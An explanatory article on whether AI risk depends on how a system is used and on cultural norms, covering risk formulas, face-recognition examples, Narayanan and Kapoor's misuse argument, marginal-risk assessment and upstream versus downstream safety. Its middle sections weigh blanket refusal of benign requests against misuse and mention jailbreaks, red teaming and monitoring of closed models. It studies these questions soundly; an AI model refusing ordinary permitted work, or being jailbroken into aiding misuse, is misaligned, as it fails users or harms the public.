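# Whether AI risk depends on how a system is used and on cultural norms

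## What risk means and how it can depend on setting and values

AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system will cause harm. People who study or regulate it usually judge it by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, then use that judgment to decide which systems to forbid, which to test and which to leave alone. They often disagree. A use of AI that is illegal in one country can be routine in another, and the same software can alarm people in one setting but seem ordinary in another.

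A face-matching program, for example, compares a camera image with stored pictures and estimates whether they show the same person. Many people use one to unlock their phones without worrying about it. Police can also use one to check every face passing on a busy street against a list of suspects. The European Union's AI Act prohibits this live police use in public places, with some exceptions. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the ban as based on the severity of the harm, regardless of its probability. In London, outside the Union, more than three million faces passed such cameras in one year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

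The risk itself may differ between the phone and the street, and between Brussels and London, or people may only judge it differently. If the risk differs, nobody can determine it by examining the software alone, and two countries with opposite rules may both be right. If only the judgements differ, at least one of those countries is wrong.

An AI model is the trained program before anyone builds it into a product or gives it a task. An AI system is a model together with the interface, data, tools and rules people use with it. A phone and a police camera could contain the same model and still be very different systems.

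### Probability and severity

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates these meanings with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers, smoking is a health risk, and the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%. Professional risk analysts mostly use the word to mean expected value, which is the probability of the event multiplied by some measure of its severity. That usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

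The AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is nearly word for word the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the basis for many international safety standards.

The arithmetic is simple. Take every outcome that could follow from using a system, multiply its probability by a number for the harm it does, and add up the products. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems while they run, write this as

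R = Σ p(ω) × L(ω)

where ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) its probability and L(ω) the size of the harm. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives a small case. An operation carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one. Its expected toll is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. In the AI case, as Banerjee and Raju point out, the probabilities depend on what the system meets once it is at work. On this definition, then, risk cannot be a fixed number attached to a model.

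Estimating probability and severity involves more choices than the formula suggests. Gasiola and colleagues show that the probability depends heavily on which event one measures. The chance that a single exchange with a system does harm may be tiny, while the chance that some exchange does harm within a year is far higher. Similarly, one social media post that slightly lowers one reader's mood seems harmless, but the effect can be significant when added up across many posts and readers. Severity has no agreed unit. Money works for damaged property and much less well for free speech, though courts sometimes put a price on a right. For example, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad.

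People can also combine probability and severity in different ways. Multiplying them gives a catastrophe a low risk score if its probability is low enough. A regulator who objects to that can look at severity first and consider probability only for harms above some severity threshold, which will produce a different list of risky systems.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) borrows a finer division from the study of natural disasters. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a volcano that may erupt. Exposure means the people or things the hazard could reach, such as villages on the volcano's slope. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt them, given their protections, and it falls if the villagers have shelters and a workable evacuation plan. If any one of these is missing, there is no risk, as with a volcano on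 an empty island.

The component of risk that matters most differs between AI systems. For a program that detects skin cancer, it is the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system, which picks the next video or advertisement, rarely does serious harm to any one person, but on a popular platform it reaches practically every user, so the main concern is how many people are exposed. Robots that keep older people company or help teach autistic children reach few people, and most of their errors are social blunders, so the main concern is how vulnerable their users are.

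Risk varies with the setting. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling water in the home of someone who needs assistance. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues add a fourth component, response, meaning the safeguards already in place. For example, a skin-cancer program that misdiagnoses some patients poses a greater risk where outdated liability law leaves it unclear who is responsible for the error. Novelli and colleagues conclude that the same system could belong in any of the AI Act's risk categories, depending on the scenario.

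So far these are questions of fact, even if the facts are hard to get. A value judgement enters when somebody has to add different harms together. The skin-cancer program can miss a tumour, or it can flag a harmless mole and send a healthy person for a biopsy. Suppose a hospital can adjust the program so that it misses one fewer tumour but causes 200 more needless biopsies. Whether this lowers the risk depends on how many needless biopsies one missed tumour is worth, which cannot be determined from patient data, however much there is. Somebody has to choose a severity weight, a number for how bad one outcome is considered to be compared with others.

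Measuring risk only by deaths still involves value judgments, because it gives every other harm a weight of zero and requires a choice about how to add up deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both come to one expected death, but Hansson argues that a person can have moral reasons to think one of them more serious. More generally, Novelli and colleagues write that risk assessment "is not a neutral tool" because it reflects how much risk a particular community is willing to run.

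### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI risk "depends on context" or "depends on culture" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The simplest claim is that how a system is used changes the probability of harm. A language model has few ways to injure anyone when it drafts birthday greetings, and many more when a clinic lets it suggest drug doses. Norms can also change the probability of harm by affecting how people use the technology. Hansson observes that the risks of the same technology can differ drastically between organisations with different attitudes to safety. A police force whose officers visually check every camera alert before approaching anyone will make fewer wrongful stops than a force that trusts the machine. Researchers can test claims like these by counting errors and injuries.

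Norms can also change how much harm an event causes. If a photo-labelling system wrongly leads a man's neighbours to believe that he drinks, he might laugh about it in one town. In another, where religion forbids alcohol, he might lose his job and his brothers might stop speaking to him. The error and its probability are the same in both towns, but the harm is far worse in the second, and an outsider with no view on alcohol could document it.

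Two communities can agree on how often something happens and what it does to people, and still disagree about how much it matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Hardly anyone disputes that flying a defective aircraft is a worse mistake than grounding a sound one. People do disagree about a chemical that has given inconclusive results in safety tests. Some would rather ban a harmless substance than permit a toxic one, and others have the opposite preference. Better tests would make both mistakes rarer, but would not show which is worse.

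Finally, norms may change only what people perceive. A person brought up to dread snakes may be terrified of a harmless grass snake. Perceived risk is how risky people say something is, which may differ from how likely it is to harm them. Researchers usually measure it with surveys. According to the encyclopedia, "risk perception" is a misleading name because the answers express attitudes and expectations rather than perceptions. Someone who rates police cameras as very risky may have overestimated the number of false alarms, or may know the number exactly and mind each one more than the neighbours do. A survey that asks only "how risky is this?" cannot distinguish the two, which makes it hard to infer from such polls that risk itself varies between cultures.

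### A worked example

Suppose a face matcher wrongly reports a match for 0.1% of people who are not the person it is looking for, and correctly recognises 90% of those who are. The figures are invented, and they keep the error rate the same in both settings for simplicity. (In practice a long list of suspects offers more chances of a false match than the single face stored on a phone.)

If a phone unlocks by face recognition, a stranger who finds it and holds it up to their own face has a one in a thousand chance of opening it through a false match. About one time in ten, the phone fails to recognize its owner, who then has to type a code. The risk is slight and falls only on the owner.

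If the same matcher is used on a street where 100,000 people walk past, 10 of them wanted by the police, the other 99,990 set off about 100 false alarms. The matcher also recognises 9 of the 10 wanted people, so only 9 of about 109 alarms are right. The matcher has not become any worse. Most of its alarms are false because the crowd contains about 10,000 innocent people for every wanted one.

Whether scanning is better than not scanning depends on how bad a missed suspect is compared with a wrongful stop. Suppose that the police stop everyone who sets off an alarm, that all 10 suspects would have walked by without the cameras, and that stopping the right person does no harm. If one wrongful stop counts as 1 unit of harm and one missed suspect as m units, the harm is 10m without cameras and m + 100 with them. Scanning does less harm when 9m is greater than 100, which means a missed suspect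 counts as worse than about 11 wrongful stops.

| | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects missed | 10 | 1 |
| Wrongful stops | 0 | about 100 |
| Total harm if a missed suspect counts as 5 wrongful stops | 50 | 105 |
| Total harm if a missed suspect counts as 50 wrongful stops | 500 | 150 |

A community that recently had a series of bombings might choose 50, while one that remembers decades of police abuse might choose 5. Both can accept every figure in the first two rows, do the arithmetic correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions.

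The facts still matter a great deal. The break-even weight falls to about 1.1 if the crowd contains 100 wanted people instead of 10, and rises to about 111 if it contains only one. Part of the disagreement may also be about how much injury a wrongful stop causes, rather than about weight. If a wrongful stop in the second community tends to end with a night in a cell, it does more harm there, and the low figure of 5 partly reflects that.

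Real error rates can be far lower than the invented one. BBC News, in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, reported that the London force had put its false alerts at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. At that rate 100,000 passers-by would produce about 0.3 false alarms. If the cameras still caught 90% of suspects, scanning would win as soon as a missed suspect counted for more than a thirtieth of a wrongful stop, and almost everybody would accept that. (The 90% is much harder to check on a real street, since nobody logs the suspect whom the camera failed to recognise.)

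The two communities would then agree only if wrongful stops were all they cared about. Many opponents of the cameras object to the scan itself, because it treats everyone in the street as a possible suspect. If each scan counts as a thousandth of a wrongful stop, 100,000 scans add as much harm as 100 wrongful stops, and the break-even weight goes back up to about 11. Better technology would remove the disagreement over wrongful stops, but the communities could disagree just as much about the harm of being scanned.

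A trial at London railway stations shows how much the benefit of facial recognition depends on who walks past the cameras. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a newspaper story republished by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The error rate per face is about the same as in the London force's report. But the trial found no suspects, so there is no benefit to weigh against the intrusion, however much one values privacy or catching suspects.

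The totals also do not show who is harmed. Eight of the ten false alerts in the London report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. BBC News reported that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant, and it is hard to conclude much either way from ten cases. But even if the imbalance held in a larger sample, the totals in the table would not change, because a wrongful stop counts as 1 unit whoever the police stop.

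### Hansson on facts and values

Researchers have long argued over whether risk is a physical fact or something that societies construct. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both positions and holds that risk is "both fact-laden and value-laden". In the face-matching example, the hundred false alarms occur whether or not either community approves of them, so risk is not just whatever people think it is. But somebody has to decide which outcomes are bad, and how bad, before a count of false alarms and misses can be turned into a level of risk. Calling an outcome a risk also implies that it is unwelcome. Hansson remarks that a tourist speaks of the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought speaks of a "chance".

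Values also bear on things that the expected-value formula leaves out, such as who takes a risk, who imposes it and whether anyone consented. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. Or the manager can release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so the formula favours sending him. Hansson thinks that a rational person could refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one person. In an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) traced many quarrels between experts and the public to experts discussing the size of a risk while members of the public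 ask what right anybody has to impose it on them.

An objectivist can reasonably reply that experts should fill in the factual rows of the table while the community separately supplies the weights. This works for the face matcher, but only because the example stipulates the error rates. Real analysts have to decide when the evidence is good enough to write down a figure, and that decision depends partly on the stakes. Hansson describes checking a revolver, concluding that it is empty, and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he would reasonably say no. New technologies make the problem worse because many of their dangers have no known probabilities. Hansson compares analysts who calculate anyway to gamblers who have dressed for the roulette table but are walking into an unexplored jungle.

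How far value judgements damage objectivity is open to dispute. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, grants that every description of a risk involves them but argues that analysts should still hold on to the ideal of objectivity. That seems right for a system with millions of logged scans, where people who disagree about policing can at least agree on a count. The ideal is much harder to follow for a new general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, because nobody can yet list the outcomes to assess.

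### Pluralism, relativism and five views of AI risk

If two communities agree on all the facts but reach opposite verdicts, value pluralism offers one way to explain how they might both be right. It is the view that there are several real values, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. A pluralist can say that both communities are responding to something that matters, one to safety from violence and the other to freedom from the police, and that reason does not determine exactly how to weigh these against each other. The pluralist can still say that a town would be wrong to give wrongful stops no weight at all.

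Cultural relativism is the view that a judgement of right, wrong or risk is correct only relative to a culture's norms. If that town's norms supported its verdict, a relativist would have to accept the verdict as correct for the town. Disagreement between cultures doesn't establish either view, since people also disagree when some of them are mistaken.

There are five competing views on how much AI risk depends on use and on norms. The first is that a model has no definite level of risk until somebody gives it a task and a setting. The second is that some risk comes with the model, because an ability such as helping to design a biological weapon is dangerous whatever the maker intended. The third, which has roots in the cultural theory of risk from anthropology, is that a community's way of life determines which dangers its members count as risks. Universalists hold a fourth view, that some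 harms, including death and serious injury, are risks in every culture, however differently cultures rank the rest. The fifth view is more democratic and holds that the people a system affects should decide which of its risks matter, because they will live with the harm and may know things about it that experts do not.

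## The view that risk lies in the use

People who think that risk lies in the use consider the question "Is this model safe?" incomplete. A model has abilities and error rates of its own, but in their view its safety also depends on who will use it, what for, and what would catch its mistakes.

Accidents are the easiest evidence to cite for this view. Cruise, a self-driving car company, expanded to San Francisco before its cars had enough training on articulated buses, which bend in the middle. Missy Cummings of George Mason University gives this example in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, and argues that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another. The same cars, running the same software, would have been safer in a city without such buses.

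Harm can also come from software that works as its makers intended. Speakers at the same workshop described a surgical training program that recorded trainees' mistakes. The trainees were so afraid of a bad record that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. A call centre automated its easy calls, which left staff with only difficult ones and made them more stressed and anxious. Testing the software alone would not have revealed either problem.

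### The phishing argument

These cases show that a system needs testing where people will use it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, work on a model alone cannot settle whether it is safe from deliberate misuse.

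Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument runs as follows:

1. A phishing email can be word for word an ordinary email. It might remind somebody of an urgent deadline and ask them to open a file.
2. The harm is in the file, or in the web page behind the link. A fraudster who wants a model to write the text does not have to show it either one.
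3. The model can therefore receive exactly the same request from a fraudster as from an office manager with a real deadline.
4. Since nothing in the requests differs, the model has to write both emails or refuse both.
5. Refusing both would block marketing, reminders and a great deal of other honest correspondence, which is hard to justify.

The model will write emails for fraudsters, so other defenses have to stop those emails. Narayanan and Kapoor point to email scanners and blacklists of harmful links, which have existed for a couple of decades and work just as well on phishing emails that people write themselves.

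A fraudster can ask for a polite reminder email without using a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to break its own rules. This problem would therefore remain even if developers eventually fixed jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept may happen.

They find the same pattern in disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. True but misleading posts can do more damage than false ones, and the essay cites research that found a 50-fold difference for vaccine hesitancy.

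Biological weapons are Narayanan and Kapoor's hardest example. They argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model could be guaranteed never to help one only if it refused all bioengineering questions. They also argue that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the difficult steps are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. This second argument is about how much a model helps, not how well it can detect a user's intentions, and it is more likely to go out of date.

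### When a blanket refusal is worth it

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material is harmful however it is used. The clearest case is sexual images of children, and Narayanan and Kapoor say developers should train models to refuse requests for them. Their other exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor corrected this after a reader pointed out the mistake. A model has no information about whether the person in the picture has agreed, just as it has none about who wants the email, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images, as many developers have it do. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worthwhile trade, because users lose much less without nude pictures than they would without emails.

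The correction shows that the argument depends on a comparison of costs. Suppose that a fraction q of some set of identical requests comes from people who will misuse the answer. Let h be the harm from helping one of them, and c the cost of refusing one honest user. Refusing everybody does less harm than helping everybody when

q × h > (1 − q) × c

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests for a reminder email comes from a fraudster. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if one phishing email is more than 999 times as bad as refusing one honest user. Now suppose 1 in 5 requests for an intimate picture involves somebody who has not consented. Refusing them all is worthwhile once one such picture is more than 4 times as bad as refusing one honest user. The model can't tell which requests are harmful in either case, but the best policy may be to comply in the first and refuse in the second. A defence inside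 the model will therefore be crude, but a crude defence is sometimes still the best one.

The authors' argument is mainly about misuse, including minor kinds such as students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They agree that studying the model itself makes sense when people rely too much on its legal or medical advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also keep red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but would change its purpose. They think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to find out instead which new abilities attackers are about to gain, so that defenders have time to prepare. They also want outsiders to run these tests, because a developer that turned its own model into the best possible hacking tool would discover a danger it could not remove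 and would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

### Marginal risk

If every useful model can be misused, regulators need some other way to tell a dangerous release from a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking at marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. The developer of an open model cannot take it back or see what people do with it.

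The procedure has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that existed before open models, and lists the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases.

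| | Automatically finding flaws in software | Faking intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before open models | Attackers already had free tools for this | People used Photoshop and later face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and fix what they find; some firms pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
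| What open models add | The authors knew of no successful malicious use | People with no special skill can make images of a specific person |
| New defences | AI can help defenders too | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can act against distribution |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The two ratings differ although both concern open models, as one would expect if risk lies in the use. A rating could also change while the models stayed the same, for example if software firms stopped fixing flaws. Kapoor and colleagues say their low rating assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and lose little ground to attackers as models improve.

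The result depends heavily on what the assessor compares a model with. Suppose that ten models are released in turn and each leads to 10% more successful attacks than the one before. Each increase looks modest, but together they bring the number of attacks to about 2.6 times the original. An assessor can avoid missing this combined increase by comparing every model with the situation before the first one. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, but somebody still has to choose the right one. They add that their procedure covers only known dangers and does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits.

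### Describing the setting

On this view, an organisation considering buying an AI system needs more than the developer's test scores. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way to work out what to measure before choosing any tests. A team talks to the people who will choose the system, use it or be affected by its results, and reads the organisation's policies and records. It then turns what people care about into specific things that someone could observe. For example, if a manager asks whether staff are relying too much on the tool and losing their skills, the team defines "over-reliance" and decides what would count as a sign of it.

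Their example is an imaginary, publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees. It wants to use AI to help hire rail operations controllers, whose work is critical to safety, in 20 regions. A vendor's tool ranks the applicants before the interviews, and staff can ask a chatbot about each one. The team records its findings in a short document called a Context Brief:

- **Roles:** the human resources staff who screen applicants, the hiring manager, and somebody from operations who answers for how well the new employees perform.
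- **Workflow and decision points:** staff can accept the ranking, override it or pass the case to somebody else. They turn to the chatbot for borderline or surprising applicants and during hiring meetings.
- **Local norms and pressures:** there are many applications and little time, and staff are getting into the habit of trusting whoever is at the top of the list.
- **How harm could happen:** hurried staff may follow the ranking without checking it, a chatbot's summary may colour their first impression, and the tool may select for the wrong skills, overlooking people who are good at handling disruption.
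- **What nobody knows yet:** how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, whether anyone records this, and whether staff read the summary before the application.

A laboratory test could show how well the tool ranks a set of old applications, but somebody has to watch recruiters at work to find out whether they ever look past the third name when they are tired. If they never look further, the tool is in effect making the decision, even if its instructions describe it as an aid to human judgement.

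Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothetical case cannot replace a real one. They also warn that many organisations lack the skills for this work, keep poor records, or have internal politics that limit what people will say. The quality of the finished brief also depends on whom it lists. At an earlier stage, the authors count job applicants among those affected, but the sample brief leaves them out of its roles, and neither list mentions the passengers whom a bad controller could endanger.

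### Rating influence and consequence

A Context Brief sets out what an organisation should find out, but does not rate the risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) offers a simple rating. It treats risk "not as an intrinsic attribute of the system itself" but as something that arises when people use the system for a particular decision. An assessor rates influence and consequence. Influence is how much weight the system's output carries compared with other evidence. Consequence is how much a wrong decision would matter, given the severity and likelihood of harm and whether anyone would notice the error in time. The paper adapts the idea from engineering standards and from guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to a summary by the DiMe Society, the guidance uses the same two factors to judge AI evidence about drugs.

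| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

Kandikatla and Radeljić rate a system that decides on bank loans as high in both influence and consequence, so the overall risk is high and a loan officer should make the final decision. A system that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequence. They rate its overall risk medium-high and want teachers or counsellors to check its predictions before acting on them. A program that schedules patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so it can run by itself while staff monitor it.

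The same program can land in different cells of the table. If a school treated the prediction about a student as one minor clue among many, its influence would fall to low and the overall rating to low-medium. The rail company could make the opposite mistake. On paper its ranking tool only supports the recruiters, which suggests medium influence and, for a safety-critical job, a medium-high rating. If the recruiters always follow the ranking, its influence is high and so is the risk. An assessor has to look at what people actually do before filling in the table. (EU law also sorts many systems by use, but starts from the purpose that the provider intends.)

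The categories are coarse, and people can reasonably disagree about them. A missed appointment is a nuisance at a travel clinic but could delay a diagnosis at a cancer clinic, so "patient scheduling" is still too vague to describe a setting. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves put credit approval under two levels of human oversight in different parts of the paper.

A larger difficulty is that both methods need an organisation that knows how it will use the system and is willing to describe that use honestly. A hospital or a rail company can do this, but a fraudster will not fill in a Context Brief, and the developer of an open model cannot list everyone who will download it.

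### Which premises depend on the model

A more capable model still could not tell which of two identical requests came from a fraudster, and neither could a brilliant secretary who received them by post. More context can help, since a model with access to the user's calendar could check whether the deadline exists. But fraudsters choose what to show the model and can make up a calendar. Honest users would also have to hand over a lot of private information, which creates its own security risk.

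How much of a crime passes through a model depends on what the model can do. In the phishing example, a person asks for some text and does the rest alone. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps, might also build the fake login page and collect the passwords. The model would then handle the harmful part and could refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this in 2024 and gave a fully automated attack as an example of what red teams should look out for. A careful fraudster can still split the job between several accounts or models. Refusals are therefore more useful than they were when models only wrote the email, but mainly against lazy criminals.

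The argument that dangerous biological information is already on the internet depends even more on when it was made. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that one of them, by OpenAI, had not tested whether AI could help somebody obtain a laboratory, chemicals and equipment. A stronger model might help with those steps, and later evidence of dangerous abilities is directly relevant to the argument.

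The low rating for finding software flaws is also out of date. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* says existing models can already mount sophisticated cyber attacks. It still argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that defenders should concentrate on the effects of misuse, because skilled attackers can use open models that have no restrictions. This version of the argument holds even if models are very capable, but it would fail if all the capable ones were closed.

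The inequality above also shows that a model's ability can change the best policy, even when the information available about its users stays the same. If a model can only improve the wording of a letter, helping a criminal does little extra harm, so h is small. If it could guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen, h might be so large that refusing a whole class of biology questions would be right even if only one user in a million meant harm.

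"Safety is not a model property" is therefore too strong as a general rule, as the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued in reply. Two models with the same users and outside defences can carry very different risks, so some people prefer to govern the models themselves. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, they argue that action during training and release can reduce the risks of later uses. But they also have to assume something about the setting, even if only that anyone in the world can download the model and some of those people are malicious. Without such an assumption, they could describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to hurt anyone.

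### The authors' position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since built the argument into a broader view of AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It recommends resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for a company to reorganise its work. The risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They expect AI to cause real trouble for poorly defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. But they doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long, since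 open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They prefer paying people to find flaws in hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so their case no longer relies on models being weak. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment (training models to behave as intended) is only one part. They write that resilience is the most neglected part and must become central.

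Narayanan and Kapoor recommend outside defences, but in the Knight essay they admit that governments have done little so far to build them, partly because resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies. If risk depends on the setting, an assessor has to count only the defences a hospital has today. A model that is good at breaking into computers is then more dangerous if its developer releases it before hospitals have fixed their software than after. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release can give defenders more time to prepare.

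## The view that some risk comes with the model

People who think that some risk comes with the model believe that, even without knowing everyone who will use a newly trained model or what for, its developer can judge whether it is too dangerous to release. Laboratories decide how securely to keep a virus in much the same way, based on how deadly it is and how easily it spreads, before anyone proposes an experiment. On this view, a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon needs similar precautions even if nobody has ever asked it to.

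In May 2024, O'Keefe defended a mild version of this view in the newsletter *Jural Networks*, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe agreed with some of their points but argued that safety is sometimes a property of the model, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or in the place where people use it. Finding the right place for a measure takes skill, so O'Keefe thought it unhelpful to rule any out in advance.

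This is a claim about where to act, which can differ from where the risk lies. A bottle of pills endangers children only in a home that has children, but it makes sense to fit a child-resistant cap at the factory because the manufacturer can't visit every home. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they also want developers to train models to refuse some requests. They differ from O'Keefe mainly over how often the developer is the right one to act.

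### Adding up the possible uses

A stronger version of the view says that the danger of releasing a model can be large whatever most people do with it. The expected harm from a release has the same form as the earlier formula for risk, with possible uses in place of outcomes:

H = Σ p(u) × h(u)

where p(u) is the probability that somebody puts the model to use u, and h(u) the harm that would follow. To work out H, a developer needs a probability for each use but does not need to know which uses will actually happen.

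Here are some invented figures for the first year after a release, with harm in arbitrary units:

| What people might do with the model | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make mistakes in office work | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Commit fraud | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Start an epidemic | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | | **1,100** |

The epidemic makes up about 91% of the expected harm, although it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Halving that chance would reduce the total by 45%, compared with 8% for ending fraud altogether. A developer who released the model and watched would probably see 100 units of harm in the first year, less than a tenth of the expected amount, and might conclude that the model was fairly safe.

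The rare use matters most when the developer loses control of the model after release. Suppose a company runs the model on its own computers and can block 99% of attempts to start an epidemic. The last row of the table then falls from 1,000 to 10, and the total falls to 110. The company can also withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. Someone reviewing a suspicious account can look at hundreds of requests together, which is much easier than judging each one as it arrives.

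A developer cannot monitor or recall copies of an open model, so safeguards that depend on doing so do not work. If the yearly chance of an epidemic stays at 1 in 1,000 for ten years, the chance of at least one is about 1%. The developer's last chance to affect that figure is the decision to release the model, before anyone has used it.

The table's weak point is the 0.001 probability of an epidemic, which nobody can measure. If the true probability is one in a million, the epidemic contributes only 1 unit and fraud becomes the largest item. Testing the model cannot settle which figure is right, because the probability also depends on how many people want to start an epidemic and how many of them have a laboratory. The table also leaves out what would have happened without the model. If the chance of an epidemic was already 0.0008, the release adds only 0.0002, and that row's marginal risk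 is 200 units instead of 1,000.

Without evidence about what a model can do, someone could use the calculation to condemn almost anything, since it is easy to imagine a catastrophic use even for a chemistry textbook. This view therefore needs tests of what models can do. The tests can't show how likely a catastrophe is, but they can sometimes show that a model wouldn't make one more likely.

### Upstream and downstream safety

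Engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices are used to assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" safety for the tests that developers of general-purpose models run to find dangerous abilities before there is any particular application.

McDermid and colleagues illustrate the downstream approach with a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use on them. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

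Traditional engineering has a procedure for judging a component before anyone knows where it will go. A safety standard for cars calls such a component a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on one such component, an electric motor. A car might have a motor at every wheel, one at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so nobody could work through them all.

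Upstream testers look only for a few abilities that could do enormous damage. Google DeepMind, for example, has set thresholds for abilities such as automating cyberattacks or helping people without expertise to develop known biological threats. McDermid and colleagues compare these abilities to an aircraft engine bursting, which engineers give special attention because it can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. But they add that, from a downstream point of view, nobody can assess an ability's risk or benefit outside an application.

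Safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while some tests of language models found that jailbreaks worked tens of percent of the time. How bad that is depends on how the model is used. A jailbreak would be embarrassing in a recipe assistant but could be disastrous in a model with expert knowledge of virology.

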